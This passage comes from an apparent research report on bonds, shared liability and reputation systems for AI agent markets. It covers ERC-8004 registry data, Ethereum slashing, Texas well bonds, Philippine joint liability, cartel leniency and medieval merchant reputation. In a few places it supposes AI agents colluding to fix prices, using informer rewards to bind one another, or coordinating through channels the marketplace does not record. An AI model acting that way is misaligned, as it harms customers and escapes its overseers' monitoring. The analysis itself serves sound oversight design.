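| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

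Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description, and 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Ownership by a few wallets isn't always a sign of fraud. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

The researchers flagged reviewers as Sybil identities if their wallets' first money came, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. Shared funding is evidence of common control but not proof, since a platform might fund wallets for many genuine users. But the largest flagged groups also behaved like automated reviewers, moving through long lists of agents and reusing the same scores and labels. The method can also miss an operator that funds each wallet from a separate source.

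Flagged ratings did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity may therefore have been filler rather than self-promotion.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues looked more closely at the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. One reviewer had written 645 of the 980 ratings these agents had received. The researchers could read the supporting documents for 219 ratings, and none of those documents identified a particular job. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found many inactive agents and little evidence that agents systematically rate one another.

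### Ratings for less than a cent

To rate an agent, a reviewer pays only the blockchain's transaction fee, which was typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Earlier drafts of ERC-8004 required an agent to authorise each reviewer. In the live version, anyone can rate an agent from any wallet that doesn't belong to the agent's owner or operators. The earlier rule would have stopped hostile strangers from leaving ratings, but an operator could still have authorised its own fake customers.

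One rating can also outweigh all the others, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and scores have almost no limits. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Scores also measure different things, and on Base, 730 "ratings" above 100 were revenue figures. Limiting scores to 100 would still leave averages easy to shift, since the typical agent needed only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.

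Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring proof of a real transaction, and limiting the total influence of wallets with the same funder. They also suggest that reviewers post a stake and lose it if a dispute succeeds. However, an operator can still pay itself for fake jobs.

A few ratings include proof of payment. On Base, 669 ratings included an x402 payment code, and 668 of those payments went through a single escrow contract, which belongs to Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. A marketplace that handles both payments and ratings can therefore supply evidence that an open registry lacks.

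Very little money was at stake in this market. Half of the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents or less. The record therefore can't show whether a good reputation would restrain an agent that handles thousands of dollars.

The records contain even less about independent checks. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed the validation registry as running only on test networks, and Xiong and colleagues found no live version by the end of their study.

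### Ethereum's forfeitures

Ethereum provides a longer record, with validators putting real money at stake since December 2020. A validator loses part of its stake, and its place in the network, if it signs messages that contradict each other. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) lists three such offences: proposing two blocks for the same time slot, voting for two different blocks in the same slot, and casting two votes where one "surrounds" the other, which would amount to rewriting the chain's history.

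These forfeitures are rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 up to 15 May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for blocks. The network identified 81% of the offences within ten slots, or two minutes. By February 2024, 414 of about 1.17 million validators had forfeited stakes, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. Consensys, which runs validators itself, says that as far as anyone knows, operating errors caused all of these cases.

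A larger incident in September 2025 fits this pattern. About 40 validators each lost roughly 0.3 ether ($1,300), about 1% of the 32-ether minimum stake. Most were linked to one company, Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. In other cases, AMBCrypto reported, operators had moved their validators to a new setup and created duplicates that signed twice. It also reported that fewer than 500 validators had been slashed since 2020.

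Most penalties on Ethereum's bonds have therefore been for carelessness. This record is encouraging for AI agents, since carelessness caused much of the harm in the team experiments, but it is weak evidence that bonds stop deliberate attacks.

### Why double-signing is easier to punish than unsafe work

The two signatures are themselves the offence, so nobody has to decide why the validator signed twice, what damage it did or what a careful validator would have done. An accuser can't forge the evidence without the validator's private key. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) describes how Ethereum also rewards a validator that submits proof of an offence, once the other validators have checked it. In the bond formula, the chance of proving a breach is close to 1 once both messages are public, and the chance of a false forfeiture is close to 0. The bond then needs to be only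 slightly larger than the gain from the breach.

Even Ethereum doesn't take stakes this way for every fault. A validator that goes offline pays only a small penalty, because it is unlikely to have done so maliciously.

Unsafe work rarely produces two signed statements that contradict each other. In the ledger example, the third agent signed only one report, and whether it was careless is a matter of judgment. A market for AI agents could still apply Ethereum's rule against signing contradictory statements to a few offences, such as signing two different logs of the same job or pledging one bond to two clients.

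A bond scheme for AI agents could also copy Ethereum's rule of penalizing validators more when many offend around the same time. About 18 days after an offence, the validator pays a second penalty that depends on how much stake other validators forfeited in the 18 days before and after its own offence. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that an isolated mistake costs little, while a mass offence that might be an attack brings the largest possible penalty. Nobody has to prove that the offenders were working together. But copies of one AI model can fail together by accident, so honest operators would pay the most for a flaw they didn't create. The rule would also give them a reason to use different models.

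### What the records leave out

Ethereum's count includes only offences that somebody detected. If two conflicting messages never reach the same observer, nobody can compare them.

Undetected breaches are probably a bigger problem in agent markets. An x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain whether or not the seller delivered. Sun, Xiong and colleagues prove that if the same escrow approval record could accompany either good or bad work, nobody can tell from that record whether the approval was wrong. A marketplace with no recorded breaches may have honest agents, or evaluators that approve everything.

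It is also hard to know what would have happened without the device. Solana, another large blockchain, has relied on its participants to agree to restart the network and take an offender's stake. According to Helius, an infrastructure company, they have never done so. Perhaps validators behave well even without automatic forfeiture, because an attack would reduce the value of their own coins. But offences may also go unrecorded on a network that doesn't punish them automatically, and Solana differs from Ethereum in many other ways.

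A marketplace for AI agents could get better evidence on bonds by requiring them for a random selection of jobs, then auditing a random sample of bonded and unbonded jobs. The audits would find some breaches that clients miss, and a lower breach rate among bonded jobs would be direct evidence that bonds change how operators and their agents behave.

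## The record of bonds, joint liability and informer rewards among people

In 2002, Texas began to require bonds from all its oil and gas producers on dates largely set by chance, which made the change close to a randomized experiment. Economists have also studied joint liability, leniency for informers and shared reputation among people, with evidence ranging from randomized trials to medieval letters.

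### Bonds: Texas oil and gas producers

When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. Texas regulators put the cost at about $2 per foot, or $6,600 for a well of average depth. A firm with few assets could avoid the bill by going out of business and leaving the state to plug its "orphan" wells. Fines had little effect on such firms. Boomhower noted in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) that Texas collected only a third of the $5.2 million in penalties it imposed in 2001 and 2002, and that the rest usually went unpaid because the firm had closed and had no assets.

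Texas had required bonds since 1991, but firms with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and did so in 76% of license renewals. From March 2002, every producer needed a bond to renew its annual license, unless it used a costly temporary alternative. The bond was $2 per foot of well, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells and $50,000 for up to 99. Nearly all bonded firms bought the bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state for damage the firm left behind and could then demand the money back from the firm. Insurers usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, but sometimes more than 10% to 15% for firms with weak finances or poor safety records. A $25,000 bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

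Each firm's renewal month depended on when it had first registered, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could separate the effect of the rule from changes in the oil market. The rule pushed an extra 5% to 7% of producers out of the industry within a year. The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left each year.

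| Size of firm | Year before the rule | Year of the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records, and environmental harm fell. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about three afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24% per lease. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison.

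The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on exits. Accidents are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the rule with several years after it, and something else may have changed in between, though none of the other rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 looks like an obvious cause. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, adds that violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones. The theory predicts this, because large firms already had assets to lose.

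The bonds seem to have driven out careless firms and made the remaining ones more careful. In the 2015 version of the study, firms that left had 42% more violations per well than firms that stayed. Among the firms that stayed, violations fell by about 16% and blowouts by 62%, compared with 19% and 67% overall. Most of the improvement therefore came from firms that stayed in business, though the figures for violations are imprecise.

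This happened even though many of the bonds were smaller than the bond condition requires. The owner of ten average wells could save $66,000 by leaving them unplugged, but the flat bond was only $25,000. Insurers probably made up much of the shortfall in deterrence, since they charged risky firms more, could ask for collateral and could pursue a firm for any money they had to pay out on its bond.

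The bonds have since lost much of their value. Texas sets the amounts by law and last revised them in 1991, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Plugging a well now costs $20,000 to $40,000, Oil & Gas Watch reports, so a $25,000 bond may cover only one well out of ten. Well-funded companies also sell declining wells to smaller operators, which sell them on until they reach someone who can't afford to plug them. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports claims that some companies produce the bare minimum of oil to avoid plugging a well. A bond scheme for AI agents would face similar problems if operators could hand risky jobs to someone with less to lose, or if the bonds stayed the same while agents handled more money.

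Small AI operators could meet a bond requirement like the one in Texas as small drillers did, by paying someone with more assets to guarantee their obligations. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, so the rule covered very small businesses. But producers needed a license to operate legally and couldn't move their wells to a state with easier rules, whereas an AI operator can move its agents to a marketplace that doesn't require bonds. Insurers in Texas could also look up a producer's past violations, but an agent using a new name would have no record to check.

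With complete logs, an insurer could see the first sign of an agent's carelessness, whereas an underground leak from a well may go unnoticed for years.

### Joint liability: Philippine borrowers

Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, ran two randomized trials with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines that lent small sums to women who ran businesses. Borrowers belonged to local centers, which typically started with 15 to 30 members, and made payments at weekly meetings. If a borrower fell behind, the other members of her five-person group were liable for her debt first, then the whole center.

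In one trial, the bank ended joint liability at about half of its 169 centers on the island of Leyte but kept the weekly meetings. Default hardly changed over almost three years. Among existing borrowers, only about 0.2% of the money owed was overdue when loans ended, and ending joint liability had no detectable effect on this share. The share of loans with anything overdue averaged 4.5%. The effect on that share was estimated less precisely, and the data are consistent with an increase of up to about three percentage points.

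Some borrowers had received their loans under joint liability but had to repay them after it ended, and they didn't default more either. They had chosen their partners and agreed to their loans under the old rule, so any change in their behavior would have come from the end of joint liability itself.

Joint liability made borrowers watch one another. After it ended, borrowers, especially newer ones, had a less accurate idea of how many payments other members had missed. But defaults didn't rise, so much of the monitoring may have been unnecessary. Joint liability may also have lost the bank customers. Centers without it had about three more active borrowers on average, and 26 of them had closed by the end of the trial, compared with 37 of the centers with it. But loans at the centers without joint liability were smaller, so the bank didn't lend more in total.

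In the other trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to joint liability, individual liability or a scheme that switched from joint to individual liability after the first loan. Repayment was again much the same across the groups. But the bank opened centers in only 68 of these villages: 27 of 43 with joint liability, 23 of 41 with individual liability and 18 of 40 with the switching scheme. Loan officers were sometimes unwilling to lend without guarantors. If they avoided the riskiest villages for that reason, the comparison makes individual liability look safer than it was.

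The trials removed the legal duty to pay for others but left most of the social pressure in place, because borrowers still repaid in front of neighbors whose good opinion they might need for an informal loan. Giné and Karlan found that borrowers with weak ties to the rest of their center were more likely to have trouble repaying once joint liability ended. Operators who meet through an online marketplace are probably more like these borrowers than the well-connected ones, so joint liability might affect them more, although, unlike villagers, they can easily take a new name.

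There is also some evidence that joint liability can spread defaults through a group, as Besley and Coate's model predicts. Giné and Karlan describe an earlier study of loan repayment after a Muslim organization issued a fatwa that led Muslims to stop repaying. In 80% of the credit groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, but the same was true of only 20% of neighborhoods. Joint liability probably played a part, since pressure from neighbors alone should have had a similar effect on whole neighborhoods. A flaw shared by copies of one model could start the same kind of collapse in a group of agents.

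Agents could monitor one another more easily than these borrowers did, by reading logs. But a bank always knows which borrower has missed a payment, whereas in the ledger example it is unclear who was at fault. The trials therefore give reason to doubt that joint liability makes members more reliable, but they don't test its other use, compensating a victim without having to find the culprit.

### Leniency for informers: American cartels

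In August 1993, the US Department of Justice revised its leniency program for cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A company that confesses early enough can avoid prosecution, and so can its staff. Its reward is immunity from punishment, whereas an informer in the reporting game for robots also receives its partners' deposits.

It is hard to measure whether a leniency program works, because nobody knows how many cartels remain secret. An increase in discoveries could mean that the authorities are catching a larger share of cartels or that there are more cartels to catch. The pattern over time is more informative. Suppose there are 100 secret cartels, the authorities find 10% of them each year, and ten new ones form to replace them. If leniency doubles the rate of detection, the authorities find 20 in the first year. Discoveries then decline as fewer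 secret cartels remain, and they settle back at ten a year if ten new cartels still form each year. If the program also deters half of the new cartels, discoveries settle at five. A jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level is therefore a sign of both better detection and stronger deterrence.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled cartel behavior and tested the predictions on every cartel charge the government brought over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But discoveries could also fall because the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, or because officials busy with confessions investigated less on their own. Brenner studied the European Commission's 1996 leniency program and did not find that it made collusion harder. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*,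 calls the evidence scarce and discusses proposals to go further by paying the first member that reports an undetected cartel.

A badly designed program can help a cartel. Buccirossi and Spagnolo showed in 2006, in a model of illegal deals between two parties, that each party can hold the other to the deal by threatening to report it for breaking the agreement. A coalition of AI agents in a market might use a reward for informers in the same way, by threatening to report any member that stopped colluding. Limiting the reward to the first informer reduces this risk.

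People also face prison under the American program. A company can reimburse a manager for a fine, but it can't serve the manager's prison sentence. AI agents can't go to prison, and if they stand to lose only a deposit, their coalition can offer to repay it. Their operators could face prison if they told the agents to fix prices. If the agents worked out the scheme themselves, holding anyone criminally responsible would be much harder, and the operator might have no crime to confess.

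Agents could provide better evidence than human informers, though. An agent could hand over every message its coalition had exchanged, which would leave less room for a false accusation. A marketplace could also estimate how many coalitions it had missed by reading a random sample of complete logs, whereas an antitrust authority can't sample secret meetings. The marketplace would lose this advantage if the agents coordinated through a channel it didn't record.

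### Group reputation: medieval merchants

*Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (Greif, 2002) describes how merchants in late medieval Europe could trade with strangers from other towns even though no impartial court had authority over both sides. If a merchant bought cloth on credit in another town and never paid, the seller's town could hold any other merchant from the buyer's town responsible for the debt. The buyer's town then had to choose between making the buyer pay and letting its other merchants lose their trade.

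This system left enforcement to the debtor's own town court, which might favor its citizens but was best placed to find him and seize his property. According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, towns punished members who cheated outsiders to protect their collective reputation. In Tirole's model of group reputation, by contrast, customers' distrust can trap a group in bad behavior. A town could avoid this trap if it compensated the victim before outsiders stopped trading with all its members.

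A seller could trade with a buyer he didn't know as long as he knew which town was liable for the buyer's debts. *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching* models this as trade between strangers who can identify one another's citizenship. The towns had to make that identification reliable, because a cheat who could pretend to come from another town would have left that town with the debt.

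AI agents have no home town, but a marketplace could play a similar role. It could verify its operators' legal identities, compensate customers on other marketplaces for its members' breaches, and recover the money from the operator at fault. The open registries described earlier do none of this. A marketplace would also need a way to hold members responsible after they left, such as a deposit that it returned only after a delay.

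Greif argues that the medieval system of shared responsibility helped trade grow until the system could no longer enforce itself, and that states gradually replaced it with courts that held individuals responsible for their own debts. If shared responsibility has similar limits among AI agents, it may be most useful while the market is small and the law is still unsettled.

Historians disagree more sharply about another of Greif's cases, the Maghribi traders. These Jewish merchants traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and often relied on agents overseas. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used their surviving letters to argue that the traders formed a coalition to keep these agents honest. In his account, members shared news about agents, and if an agent cheated one member, the others refused to hire him too.

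Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of the cited examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement.

Greif replies to an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He objects that many of the legal actions they cite had nothing to do with trade, and maintains that courts played only a marginal role. In *The Maghribi traders*, he adds that he had always acknowledged that the traders used courts for various purposes.

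Both sides of the debate over the Maghribi traders accept that the traders used courts and that reputation mattered to at least some of them. The two sides disagree about how much courts and reputation each contributed and whether the traders punished cheats as a group. The case is therefore weak support for relying on group reputation without an adjudicator.

A market for AI agents could produce better evidence on this question. Historians have only the letters that survived, and a merchant who stopped hiring someone may never have written down why. A marketplace could record every rejected offer, the information the customer had seen and any ruling against the agent. Researchers could then check whether customers avoided an agent after a breach against someone else, and whether they waited for an adjudicator to rule first.
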